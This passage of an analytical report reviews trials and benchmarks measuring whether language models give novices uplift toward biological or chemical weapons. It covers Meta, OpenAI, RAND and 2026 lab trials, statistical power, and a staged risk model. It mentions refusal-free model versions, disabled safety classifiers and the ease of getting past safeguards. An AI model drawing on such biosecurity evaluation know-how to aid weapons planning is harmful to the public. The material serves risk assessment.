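In Meta's trial, Llama 3 had more support than GPT-4 did in OpenAI's. It could search the web, read PDF files and run code, and Meta gave it a searchable collection of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. The trial therefore tested more than the facts stored in the model's weights, which WMDP mainly measures. The added support should have made uplift more likely.

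Meta found no significant uplift overall, for either model alone, or for the chemical or biological scenarios alone. It concluded that there was a low risk that releasing Llama 3 would increase the danger of chemical or biological attacks.

The main weakness is how little Meta reported. It did not give the number of teams, their average scores, the estimated difference or the margin of error. It mentioned a preliminary study with a power analysis, which showed that the sample was large enough, but not the effect size that the analysis assumed. Meta also did not say whether teams were randomly assigned to receive the model, or whether participants used a version without refusals. The last omission matters most for an open-weight model, because if the teams used the standard chat version, the trial tested the model only as Meta released it, while an attacker could use an altered version like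 the one Gopal and colleagues tested.

Even a fully reported trial of this design would answer only part of the question. A planning task can show whether a model helps people find scattered information, combine it, spot gaps and produce a plan that experts consider plausible. If the model doesn't improve the plans, that is evidence that it doesn't turn an untrained person into a competent planner within a day.

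The Llama 3 trial cannot show whether the people who wrote a plan could carry it out. Its "probability of success" is an expert's opinion of a document, and a model that writes fluently could improve the document without improving the outcome. Ho and Berg cite the trial as an example of a text-based exercise that misses the manual side of tacit knowledge, and they add that such evaluations barely test access to laboratories and equipment. A better plan might therefore bring little real progress.

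A six-hour writing exercise can also miss a benefit of using a model. Participants run no experiments, so they never have to work out why one failed, and a model might help most with such troubleshooting over a longer project. A finding of no uplift in planning therefore does not rule out uplift in the laboratory, which later trials measured directly.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also reports a cybersecurity trial. Meta asked 62 employees, 31 experienced in offensive security and 31 novices, to attempt a simulated hacking challenge using only the internet, then a different challenge of similar difficulty using both the internet and Llama 3 405B. Neither group improved significantly. Because everyone used the model second, practice could have raised the later results, but a slightly harder second challenge could have cancelled out a real benefit. Giving half the participants the model first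 would have controlled for the practice effect.

### What size of gain could these trials have detected?

A trial's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real effect, rises with the size of the effect and the number of participants, and falls as individual results become more varied. For two groups of n₁ and n₂ participants whose scores have a standard deviation s, the standard error of the difference between the averages is

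SE = s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

A difference is significant at the usual 0.05 level if it exceeds about 1.96 standard errors. Because chance moves the observed difference above or below the true effect, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors for a trial to detect it 80% of the time. An effect of this size is called the minimum detectable effect.

When people work in teams, the sample size n is the number of teams. RAND's main comparison therefore had 4 results on one side and 8 on the other, although 36 people took part. The standard error calculated from the published scores is 0.46 points. With so few teams, the multiplier rises from 2.8 to about 3.1, so the minimum detectable effect was about 1.4 points on the nine-point scale, and the trial would often have missed a smaller gain. A 1.4-point gain would have raised the average plan from 3.5 to 4.9, which on RAND's scale is roughly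 the difference between a plan with multiple or significant flaws and one with several modest flaws.

OpenAI acknowledges that its trial could detect only very large effects. With 25 people in each group, the smallest detectable effect is about 0.8 standard deviations. If we assume, for illustration, that individual scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, this would be about 1.6 points out of 10.

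| Trial | Comparison | Minimum detectable gain | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 4 teams against 8 | about 1.4 points out of 9 | −0.22 |
| OpenAI, experts | 25 people against 25 | about 0.8 standard deviations, or 1.6 points out of 10 if s = 2 | +0.88 in accuracy |
| OpenAI, students | 25 people against 25 | the same | +0.25 in accuracy |
| Meta, chemical and biological | number of teams not reported | cannot be calculated | not reported |
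| Meta, cybersecurity | 62 people, each tested both ways | about 0.36 standard deviations of the change per person | not reported |

On the same assumption, if GPT-4 truly raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points, a trial of this size would find a significant result only about one time in three. Detecting that gain reliably would take about 80 experts in each group. Detecting the students' smaller gain of 0.25 points would take about 1,000 students in each.

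It is unclear how small a gain Meta's chemical and biological trial could have detected. With 10 teams in each condition, it would have detected only a gain of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, and with 50 teams, about 0.6 or more. Its separate results for each model and each type of weapon were less sensitive because they used fewer teams. Halving the number of teams in each condition makes the smallest detectable gain about 1.4 times as large.

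"No significant uplift" therefore means that the data are compatible with no uplift, which is a weaker statement than "no uplift". In the RAND trial, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.2 to +0.8 points. This is fairly good evidence that these two models, with their safeguards on, did not improve plans by a full point, but it does not rule out an improvement of half a point. For OpenAI's experts, the interval would run from about −0.3 to +2.0 points if the standard deviation was 2, a range that includes both no effect and an effect that most people would call large.

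To show that a model gives no meaningful uplift, researchers would have to decide in advance how much uplift matters, then run a trial large enough for the whole confidence interval to fall below that level. OpenAI said it did not know what size of gain would be meaningful. It tried using a score of 8 out of 10 as a warning level, and more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it on almost every task, but the differences were again not statistically significant.

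Counting the people who pass a threshold addresses the real concern more directly than averaging scores, since a single capable attacker could be enough, but it requires more participants. If one in ten people reached the threshold with the internet alone, a trial with 25 people in each group would reliably detect only a rise to more than four in ten. Detecting a doubling to two in ten would require about 200 people per group, as calculated earlier.

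Small samples were normal at the time. Zhang and colleagues note that some earlier uplift studies had only 8 to 10 participants and gave them less time than the Zhang trial did.

### WMDP scores beside the trial results

Only two models in these studies have both a WMDP-Bio score and a result from a comparison with the internet, and for one of them the match is approximate.

| Model | WMDP-Bio score | Result with people |
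|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, chat version | 66.7% | no estimate of uplift (Gopal and colleagues) |
| Llama 2 70B, altered version | not found | no estimate of uplift (Gopal and colleagues) |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.0% for the April 2024 version | no significant uplift (Meta) |
| Llama 3 405B | not found | no significant uplift (Meta) |
| GPT-4 | 81.6% on the longer version of the test | +0.88 points for experts and +0.25 for students, neither significant (OpenAI) |
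| LLM A and LLM B, unnamed | not found | −0.22 points, not significant (Mouton and colleagues) |

Meta's trial probably used the July 2024 version of the 70-billion-parameter model, which may have scored slightly differently from the April version. The experts in OpenAI's trial used a research version of GPT-4 that may also differ from the version tested on WMDP.

These results do contradict the most alarming reading of the scores. GPT-4 answered about 80% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, well above the 60% attributed to human experts, but the average student in the trial gained only a quarter of a point. If using GPT-4 had been like working with a skilled and patient specialist, most incomplete answers should have become nearly complete, and even a trial with 25 people in each group would probably have detected the change.

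There may still be a weaker link between scores and uplift, but these trials cannot test for it. Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 scored nearly the same, so they would be expected to give similar uplift whether or not scores predict it. Llama 2 70B scored about 13 points below Llama 3 70B and would have provided a contrast, but its study had no comparison group. The tasks and marking schemes also differed, so a one-point gain in OpenAI's trial is not equivalent to a one-point gain in RAND's.

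A proper test of whether these scores predict uplift would give the same task to several groups using models with very different scores, such as Llama 2 7B (55%) and Llama 3 70B (80%). Zhang and colleagues observe that uplift studies typically assess only one model. Cost is probably part of the reason, because researchers would need about 250 people in each group to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation between two groups.

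## Do benchmark gains turn into human gains in the trials of 2026?

Three studies published in 2026 gave novices much stronger models than those in the early trials. Several of these models scored about twice as high as human experts on the VCT, so if benchmark scores predict uplift, it should be easiest to find in these studies. One study measured laboratory work, another measured answers to benchmark questions, and the third graded written plans. With a model's help, novices answered several times as many benchmark questions correctly, but their laboratory work improved modestly at most.

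### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the laboratory trial and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's authors says it was meant to find out whether novices could use models to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

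1. The team recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques.
2. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models. The team then randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.
3. Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks. Three of these formed the core sequence, which stands in for making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.
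4. The team gave them goals but no protocols. They had to work out the method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked.
5. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard.

The developers' safety classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests, were off. This makes the trial more relevant to open-weight models.

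The table shows how many people completed each task. The counts for the individual tasks follow from the published percentages, differences and ratios.

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | With models (77 people) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 59 (77.6%) | 63 (81.8%) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing human cells | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
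| Assembling DNA | 14 (18.4%) | 12 (15.6%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 9 (11.8%) | 14 (18.2%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (6.6%) | 8 (10.4%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| Whole core sequence | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The team preregistered the core sequence as its main outcome. One more success in the model group would have made the two rates almost equal, and two more would have reversed their order, so the result is no evidence that the models hindered participants. It is also weak evidence that they didn't help, because the interval includes more than a doubling.

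The team chose the size of the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of participants would complete the core sequence with the internet and 40.4% with models, but far fewer did. Outside forecasters also overestimated. In a companion study, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, biology experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) forecast 12.0% with the internet and 27.0% with models. The team and the forecasters both expected models to more than double the success rate. Because so few people in the internet group succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

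The cell-growing task gave the clearest sign of a benefit. Half the model group had succeeded by day 31 and half the internet group by day 45, and successful participants typically needed three attempts with models and four without. The difference in final success rates, 13.6 percentage points, was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, a significant difference (p = 0.025).

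That last p-value slightly overstates the evidence that the models helped. The team used a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement, and a two-sided test would have given about 0.05. The team also tested several tasks without adjusting for the higher chance of a false positive. Excluding dropouts can also distort a comparison, but the two groups lost almost the same number of people, 12 and 13.

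### How large could the laboratory benefit be?

Because so few people finished the harder tasks, the team decided afterwards to combine all five in one statistical model. In outline, it describes the probability p that person i succeeds at task j as

log(p / (1 − p)) = aⱼ + uᵢ + bⱼ · xᵢ

Here aⱼ is how easy the task is and uᵢ is the person's skill. The value of xᵢ is 1 for people with access to language models and 0 for the others, so bⱼ is the benefit of access on that task. The analysis assumes that these benefits vary around a common average, so the estimate for each task also uses data from the other tasks.

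The team estimated that access multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. The estimated probability of any benefit is 85.5%.

Borrowing from the other tasks, where results were better, raises the ratio for the core sequence from the observed 0.79 to a combined estimate of 1.32. That is reasonable if language models help with all laboratory work in much the same way, but it is harder to accept for DNA assembly, because the models in the chat logs often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The upper limit is more useful for judging risk, since it implies that the models of mid-2025 are unlikely to have tripled a novice's success rate on a typical task.

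The model group also made more partial progress. The team divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group than of the comparison group got that far. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives 16 out of 17, presumably because it counts the steps differently. These tallies overstate the evidence because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a lead at the start of a task carries through the rest of the count. When the team analysed each task as a whole, the probability that models helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96%.

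### Why did strong models help so little?

The trial's paper suggests two reasons for the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results. Novices lack the knowledge of the experts who write the benchmark questions, so they may not notice when an answer is wrong. The participants may also not have used the models as effectively as they could have. Some hardly used them, while others generated up to 1.4 million tokens, and 40% never uploaded an image for the models to examine.

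The usage data give the second explanation little support. People who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more successful at growing cells. Heavy use could still have helped if the people who were struggling used the models most, because their difficulties would hide the benefit. The trial did not randomise how much people used the models, so it cannot settle this.

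Between the second and eighth weeks, the model group grew less confident that the models were helping, while the internet group increasingly believed that models would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. The researchers think demonstration may teach sterile technique, or how to recognise healthy cells, better than text does.

The DNA assembly task shows that a model can speed up work without improving it. The model group sent its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups asked for the correct materials at similar rates, and novices who could not judge the models' suggestions made their mistakes earlier.

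The tasks were easier than a real project in some ways, because the team supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not require participants to join the tasks into one continuous project. The team also warns against treating the result as a worst case, because newer models, more practised users or tools built around a model could increase the benefit.

### Benchmark questions with a model's help

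Zhang and colleagues found much larger gains when they gave novices benchmark questions instead of laboratory work. Ten people without scientific backgrounds spent two months on written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 people with scientific backgrounds and some programming experience usually did one longer computer task each, with or without models. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which were also available in the laboratory trial.

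The team reports that, across eight sets of tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in success rates. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times.

The table gives percentage scores for seven of the tests. The figure for o3 alone comes from SecureBio's earlier results on the whole VCT.

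| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts without models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.2 | 43.8 (o3) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4 | 41.3 | 31.0 | 41.1 (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | not found | 25.3 | 32.5 | 49.2 |
| LAB-Bench | not found | 42.2 | not found | 60.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | not found | 27.8 | not found | 21.1 (best) |
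| DNA fragment design | 16.7 | 77.8 | not found | not found |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2 | 53.4 | not found | not found |

Novices with models beat the expert average on three of the four tests that had one. On the VCT, the margin was 5.5 points. But the experts worked without models and under a tighter time limit, so the result does not show that novices would match experts if both had the same help.

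On most tests, the best model scored higher alone than novices did with help from models. If o3's score is a fair guide to the VCT questions the novices received, novices with models closed (27.7 − 5.1) / (43.8 − 5.1) = 58% of the gap between the internet-only score and the model's own. The novices failed to submit some answers that the models got right. Consistent with this, people who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

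Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, was an exception. Novices with models scored 27.8% on it, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on such questions. But the team stopped collecting answers to the exam early because a few participants had found its questions posted in full online. Leaked answers could account for some of the advantage.

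Models brought no gain on Long-Form Virology, a complex design task. The team gave every participant the key scientific paper and suggests that this removed most of what the models could add. If that is right, the models' main contribution was finding and summarising knowledge. A missing section in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected this test.

The small groups limit how far the results apply to other people. The ten non-scientists answered many questions under both conditions, so the estimate is fairly precise for them but less informative about novices in general. The other 47 people would form groups of about 12 if split evenly across two sets of computer tasks and two conditions. Most of the people on the written tasks were in-house staff, and some participants had experience in evaluating language models, so they may have used the models better than ordinary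 beginners. They earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, which may have given them little reason to persist with only a search engine.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. That percentage matches 69 out of 77, but the study had only 57 participants, so some people were probably counted more than once.

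### Two open-weight models with equal VCT scores

The third trial compared two open-weight models, Beam and Kimi K3. Reflection, which developed Beam, wanted to know whether releasing it would add to the risk from models already available. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the company recruited 20 people with no scientific background and no more than an undergraduate education. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, without knowing which they had.

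Each person had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus, with only the model for help. An expert marked the plans against 14 weighted requirements, which made up 80% of the score. The other 20% depended on how far the plan progressed correctly through the stages in order.

| Measure | Beam | Kimi K3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, 107 text-only questions | 52.0% | 50.5% | 21.1% |
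| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 61.0% | 60.0% | about 31% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.5% | 59.3% | about 33% |
| High-risk biology requests refused | 64.6% | at most 35.9% | not applicable |
| Average score in the trial | 0.4 | 6.6 | not tested |
| Median score in the trial | 0 | 0 | not tested |
| Participants who scored above zero | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | not tested |

Both models scored more than twice as high as the experts on the VCT, and the 1.5-point difference between them could easily be chance. Judging by the VCT, they should help users equally. The average scores in the trial were far apart, but one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the Kimi average falls to about 1. If the two models were equally helpful, the Kimi group would have at least two of the three non-zero scores half the time.

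Refusals could also explain part of any real difference, since Beam refused many more dangerous requests than Kimi K3 on a separate test. Refusals would matter less to an attacker who had removed them.

Reflection concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The low scores support this for most participants, since 17 of the 20 scored zero. But the trial had no internet-only group, so it did not measure uplift in the strict sense. The Kimi user who scored 56 is also hard to dismiss, because one success in ten is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 45%. Nobody knows how that person would have done with a search engine, and nobody tested the plan in a laboratory.

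### Why do the results on screen and in the laboratory differ?

The choice of models cannot explain much of the difference between the first two studies, because both used models of the same generation. Chance cannot easily explain it either, because the studies' intervals barely overlap. With a starting accuracy of 5%, the interval Zhang and colleagues report corresponds to a 2.4- to 5.3-fold rise in success rate, while the laboratory team's interval for a typical task ends at 2.6-fold.

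A large gain over the internet on the VCT is partly a product of the test's design. The VCT leaves out questions that a web search can answer, so an internet-only group is almost bound to do badly. Novices without models scored 5.1%, which is not far above guessing. The laboratory tasks were not selected this way, and more than half the internet group managed to grow cells. The gain on the VCT would be smaller if it included questions that a search engine can answer.

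The two studies also defined success differently. On a benchmark, a novice can succeed by copying the model's answer, so the result partly measures the model's own score again. In the laboratory, the novice still has to carry out the model's advice, notice when something has gone wrong and find out why.

Time in the laboratory also helped the internet group. Participants had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, so they could learn from failed experiments. This may be why the models did more to help participants grow cells sooner than to raise the final success rate. Benchmark questions give no such feedback, and the internet-only scores in the study by Zhang and colleagues hardly improved with extra time.

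Errors also do more damage in a long task than on a benchmark, where a wrong answer affects only one question. A wrong choice of materials, for example, can ruin everything that follows it. Even when novices with models said they were completely certain of a benchmark answer, they were right only about 45% of the time.

The Beam trial suggests that task length matters even without laboratory work. Its participants only had to write, and their models were excellent at virology questions, but most of them scored zero. VCT questions present a ready-made problem to judge, whereas these participants had to work out for themselves which problems a complete plan must solve, and in what order. The large gain in designing DNA fragments is a partial exception, since that task also had several steps. But it had a precise goal and a program could check the result, so it suited models that can write code.

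### What follows for the models of 2023 and 2024?

The laboratory trial gives a rough upper limit on how much the earlier models could have helped novices. Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mixtral were weaker than o3 at biology, and they could not read the photographs that 60% of the model group uploaded. If weaker models do not help novices more than stronger ones, the trial's upper limit of 2.6 times on a typical task applies to them too, and their true effect was probably smaller. They may even have slowed people down, as Llama 2's invented facts did in the MIT hackathon. The limit does not apply to trained biologists, who can recognise bad advice and ask better questions.

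The gains that Zhang and colleagues found do not carry over directly to early models, because an assisted novice's score depends on how well the model itself can answer the questions. Llama 4 Maverick, which is newer than any of the early models, scored 27.3% on the text-only VCT. If novices using it had closed the same 58% of the gap to its score, they would have scored about 18%, below the experts' 22%. With Llama 3 they would probably have scored lower still. This estimate is rough because it mixes two sets of questions and assumes that people would use a weaker model equally well. But it suggests that novices with early open models would have done better than novices with only the internet, without reaching expert level.

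The Beam trial also casts some doubt on how much Llama 2 contributed to participants' progress in the hackathon. One hackathon participant nearly succeeded, while almost everyone in the Beam trial scored zero despite having more time and far stronger models, though the tasks and marking differed. The hackathon participants could also search the web, and some had studied biology, which may explain much of that progress.

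## Why might a model know the answers and still give little help towards a weapon?

Making a biological weapon takes several kinds of work, and a language model may help with only some of them. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review led by Aidan Peppin of the AI company Cohere, describes the work as a chain of stages: forming a harmful intention and an idea, gathering information, doing the laboratory work, testing the result and releasing it. An attempt that fails at any stage fails altogether, so even a model that knows all the answers changes little if most attempts would fail at a stage where those answers don't help.

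### The chain in numbers

Let K be the probability that a would-be attacker acquires the knowledge a project needs. Let M be the probability of then obtaining the materials and equipment, L the probability of then succeeding in the laboratory, and T the probability of getting through testing and everything after it. The probability of overall success is the product

P = K × M × L × T

Suppose, for illustration, that M, L and T are each 0.3. The table shows the effect when a model improves only the knowledge stage.

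| K without the model | K with the model | Overall success without | Overall success with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.4% | 2.7% | 1.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5% | 2.2% | 4 |

The dispute is largely about how much a lack of knowledge holds people back. Sceptics think a determined person can already find most of what a project needs, so a model has little to add. Their opponents think many people get stuck because they don't know enough, and that a model could help them past that point.

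A model that improves only the knowledge stage can multiply the overall chance of success by at most 1/K. If half of those who try can already get the knowledge from the internet, even a perfect model can only double that chance. The other stages do not affect this ratio, but they do affect the absolute gain. With M, L and T at 0.1 each, the fourfold improvement in the second row would raise the chance of success from 0.02% to 0.08%.

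A benchmark score does not provide a value for K, the user's chance of acquiring the necessary knowledge, because the user must also ask the right questions and recognise wrong answers. A model that answers 80% of the WMDP biology questions therefore does not give its user an 80% chance.

The simple product leaves out two complications that work in opposite directions. A model might help at several stages, and a 1.5-fold improvement at each of three stages would multiply the chance of success by about 3.4. But people can also repeat a stage they have failed. If each attempt succeeds 20% of the time, someone who can make five attempts has a 67% chance of passing the stage. Raising the rate per attempt to 30% increases that chance to 83%, a 1.24-fold improvement, and in that case the model mainly saves time and materials.

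Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, used a chain of this kind to ask whether the greater biological risk comes from the many people with few resources or from a small number of powerful actors. In their model, a powerful actor would probably be responsible for any given event, even though weak actors are far more numerous. The powerful actor's advantage shrinks quickly as the number of stages falls. If a well-equipped team is three times as likely as a novice to pass each stage, it is 3⁶ = 729 times as likely to pass six stages, but only 27 times as likely to pass three. Technology that removes stages therefore helps novices most. A model that explains a stage well but leaves the novice to carry it out does not remove that stage.

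### Is knowledge the obstacle?

The sceptics' simplest argument is that the information is already online. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* cites the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which concluded in January 2024 that language models did not significantly increase the risk because they added no new information to what was on the internet. Jasper Götting of SecureBio disputes that inference in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, contrasting asking a question and getting a synthesised answer with searching for the pieces and probably failing to find them. An online document does not raise K for someone who cannot find or understand it, so the commission's point applies best to people who already know the field.

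Someone who gets correct answers from a model still needs a laboratory. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* stresses the need for specialist training, equipment and materials, and cites estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. Ho and Berg quote virologists who say that suitable laboratories are expensive to set up and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg also give two possible replies, that many people already have access to such facilities and that an attacker might not need them.

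Testing is another obstacle. Ho and Berg cite Norwood's argument that AI may well help with design, but that a developer must still test repeatedly in the real world, and that projects tend to stall when they move from design to physical work. Even if a model suggests what to try next, someone has to run the experiment to learn the result.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the most detailed case for the importance of practical skill. She is a George Mason University researcher who studies weapons programmes, and she argues that written instructions, however detailed, contain only part of what their authors know. Her main example is a Soviet weapon that one institute designed and a plant in Kazakhstan had to produce. The plant received extensive protocols and samples but took five years to succeed. Scientists from the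 institute had to come and work beside the plant's staff, and adapting the process to the new site took three years of experiments.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley identifies several kinds of knowledge that the documents lacked. Individuals have skills they may be unaware of using. Teams have shared knowledge that no single member fully has and that tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Every laboratory has its own equipment, supplies and conditions, so a protocol written elsewhere needs changes. By her account, even an error-free answer from a model is only another written instruction, and a novice cannot tell it from a wrong answer.

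The Soviet case is strong evidence that documents are not enough, since the people who received them were professionals with state support. How well the case applies to a small group is less clear, because the plant had to produce a weapon on an industrial scale. The staff also had no adviser they could question at any hour, as they could a model. If they struggled partly because nobody on site could explain a failure, a good model might have shortened the delay, though it probably would not have shortened the experiments.

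Past biological attacks are too rare to show which obstacle matters most. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in history, which makes it hard to say whether lack of knowledge is what stops people. The article also notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet attacks remain extremely rare. Most people with the knowledge evidently do not want to use it this way, but that does not show what stops the few people who do want to carry out an attack. For them, K may be much lower, and they are the people a model might help.

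### Why knowledge might still matter

Li and colleagues give three reasons for testing knowledge despite the other obstacles, and each corresponds to a different part of the calculation. First, if automation and outsourcing make equipment and materials easier to obtain, M and perhaps L rise, and the same improvement in K adds more to the overall probability, P. Second, if some knowledge helps a person get around the controls on materials, a model that improves K also improves M. Third, knowledge of a more dangerous option raises D, the damage from a successful attack, so the expected harm, P × D, rises even if P stays the same.

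Ho and Berg question how much of the practical difficulty depends on manual skill. In their reading, expert virologists consider manual skill an important obstacle, but not much more important than others. Anyone who thinks the barrier is tacit knowledge in general, not just manual skill, should therefore become more concerned when models do well on tests such as the VCT, even though those tests involve no laboratory work.

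Götting suggests that people call some knowledge tacit because they cannot remember its many scattered details without years of experience to connect them, whereas a model can retain them without ever doing an experiment. This explanation fits diagnosing a failed experiment, where the difficulty is connecting a symptom with its cause, but not keeping cells free of contamination, which a person can understand perfectly and still do badly.

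The distinction also helps to explain the laboratory trial, in which novices with models far stronger than Llama 3 were no more likely to complete all three core tasks than novices with only the internet. A colleague's advice is useful to someone who can carry it out and describe what happened. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) accept in *BioTIER* that the trial points to a gap between benchmark knowledge and laboratory capability. This is a significant concession because the paper comes from SecureBio, which helped to create the VCT. They also note signs of some benefit on individual subtasks.

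### Can a model put practical skill into words?

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further than Ho and Berg and argue that safety assessments should stop counting on tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of the three models they questioned was Llama 3.1 405B, the largest early open-weight Llama. The other two, GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were closed.

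*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, sets out Brent and McKelvey's reasoning. They define tacit knowledge as knowledge that is relevant to a technical project but hard to put into words. They argue that it breaks down into separate capabilities, such as choosing between methods or handling unexpected problems, and that a model may be able to give guidance on each. Once someone puts a piece of tacit knowledge into words, it is no longer tacit, and a reader can learn it without an apprenticeship.

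Brent and McKelvey support this with the case of a Norwegian terrorist who built a bomb without formal scientific training, relying heavily on online sources and overcoming repeated technical problems. They judge his chemical work to be more complex than the laboratory manipulation of animal viruses. They also report that, in their own dialogues, the three models gave accurate guidance for a virology task and that this guidance would apply to other viruses. They conclude that models can already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon.

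The dialogues are much stronger evidence about what the models could write than about what a novice could do. The models included Llama 3.1 405B, whose refusals a user could remove. RAND's summary describes Brent and McKelvey's own conversations, and mentions neither a trial with novices nor a comparison with the internet. People who understand a project can ask precise questions and notice a bad answer. The dialogues also do not show that someone following the guidance would succeed in a laboratory. In terms of the chain, they suggest that a model can supply much of what K requires, but they do not measure K for a novice or L for anyone.

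The Norwegian case also partly supports the sceptics, because it shows that a determined amateur could get far with the internet and no language model. That leaves less room for a model to help. A single success is also a poor guide to the odds, because it leaves out everyone who tried something similar and gave up. And skill in chemistry may not carry over to work with living cells, which can fail for reasons that are hard to see.

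Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to this definition of the problem, though she does not name the RAND paper. She accepts that scientists can put some tacit knowledge into words when they work side by side, but says that analysts who reduce it to tips of that kind leave out unconscious skill and the shared knowledge of teams. The disagreement is partly about what "tacit" means. Models may well be able to supply knowledge that someone could explain but usually does not, but where a skill comes only with practice, a good explanation can at most shorten the practice.

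Brent and McKelvey's argument concerns instructions, but McKelvey has also addressed physical access. In an article quoted in Hiebert's *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*, McKelvey, RAND's president Jason Matheny and a co-author concede that some people cannot get into a suitable laboratory, but say that technological progress is breaking down such barriers. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that people have made claims of this kind about each new biotechnology since the 1980s. Her history is a good reason to ask for evidence that barriers are falling, although a prediction that was premature several times could still come true.

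### What happens when someone fills in the chain?

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates every stage for one narrow scenario, in which an individual or very small group makes a virus and causes an epidemic. Righetti wrote it for GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance. His model multiplies six quantities, including the number of people of each type, the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who would try in a given year, and how often an attack would grow into an epidemic.

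The table shows his estimates for the laboratory stage. The "with AI" column describes a hypothetical future system that raises science graduates' success rate by ten percentage points and helps with planning.

| Group | Number of people | Could make the virus now | Could make it with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 2 |
| Graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 11 |
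| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 10 |

In Righetti's model, the same AI system doubles one group's success and multiplies another's by eleven, so a single uplift figure for an AI system can be misleading. Much of the disagreement between sceptics and their opponents may arise because they picture different people. Righetti also assumes that the system would double the share of people without a biology PhD who try in a given year, an effect that no knowledge test could detect.

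Overall, he estimates that the system would raise the annual probability of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. His 90% ranges are 0.02% to 1.4% without the system and 0.15% to 13% with it. The ranges overlap, and the top of each is at least 70 times the bottom. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower medians, 0.1% without the system and 0.6% with it.

These figures are not estimates for Llama 3 or Mixtral. Righetti's higher figure depends on a ten-point gain in the laboratory, but in the trial, which used much stronger models than these two, novices with a model completed all three core tasks no more often than novices without one, though they did better on most of the individual tasks. Righetti's quantitative model is useful because it shows each assumption, so a critic can change one and see the effect.

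Better data on the other stages will be hard to get. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says key evidence about malicious actors and their technical bottlenecks remains confidential. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts consider uplift hard to quantify even where researchers can test it, because biological data vary, settings differ, and tacit knowledge plays a role.

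### What did experts expect if models matched virologists?

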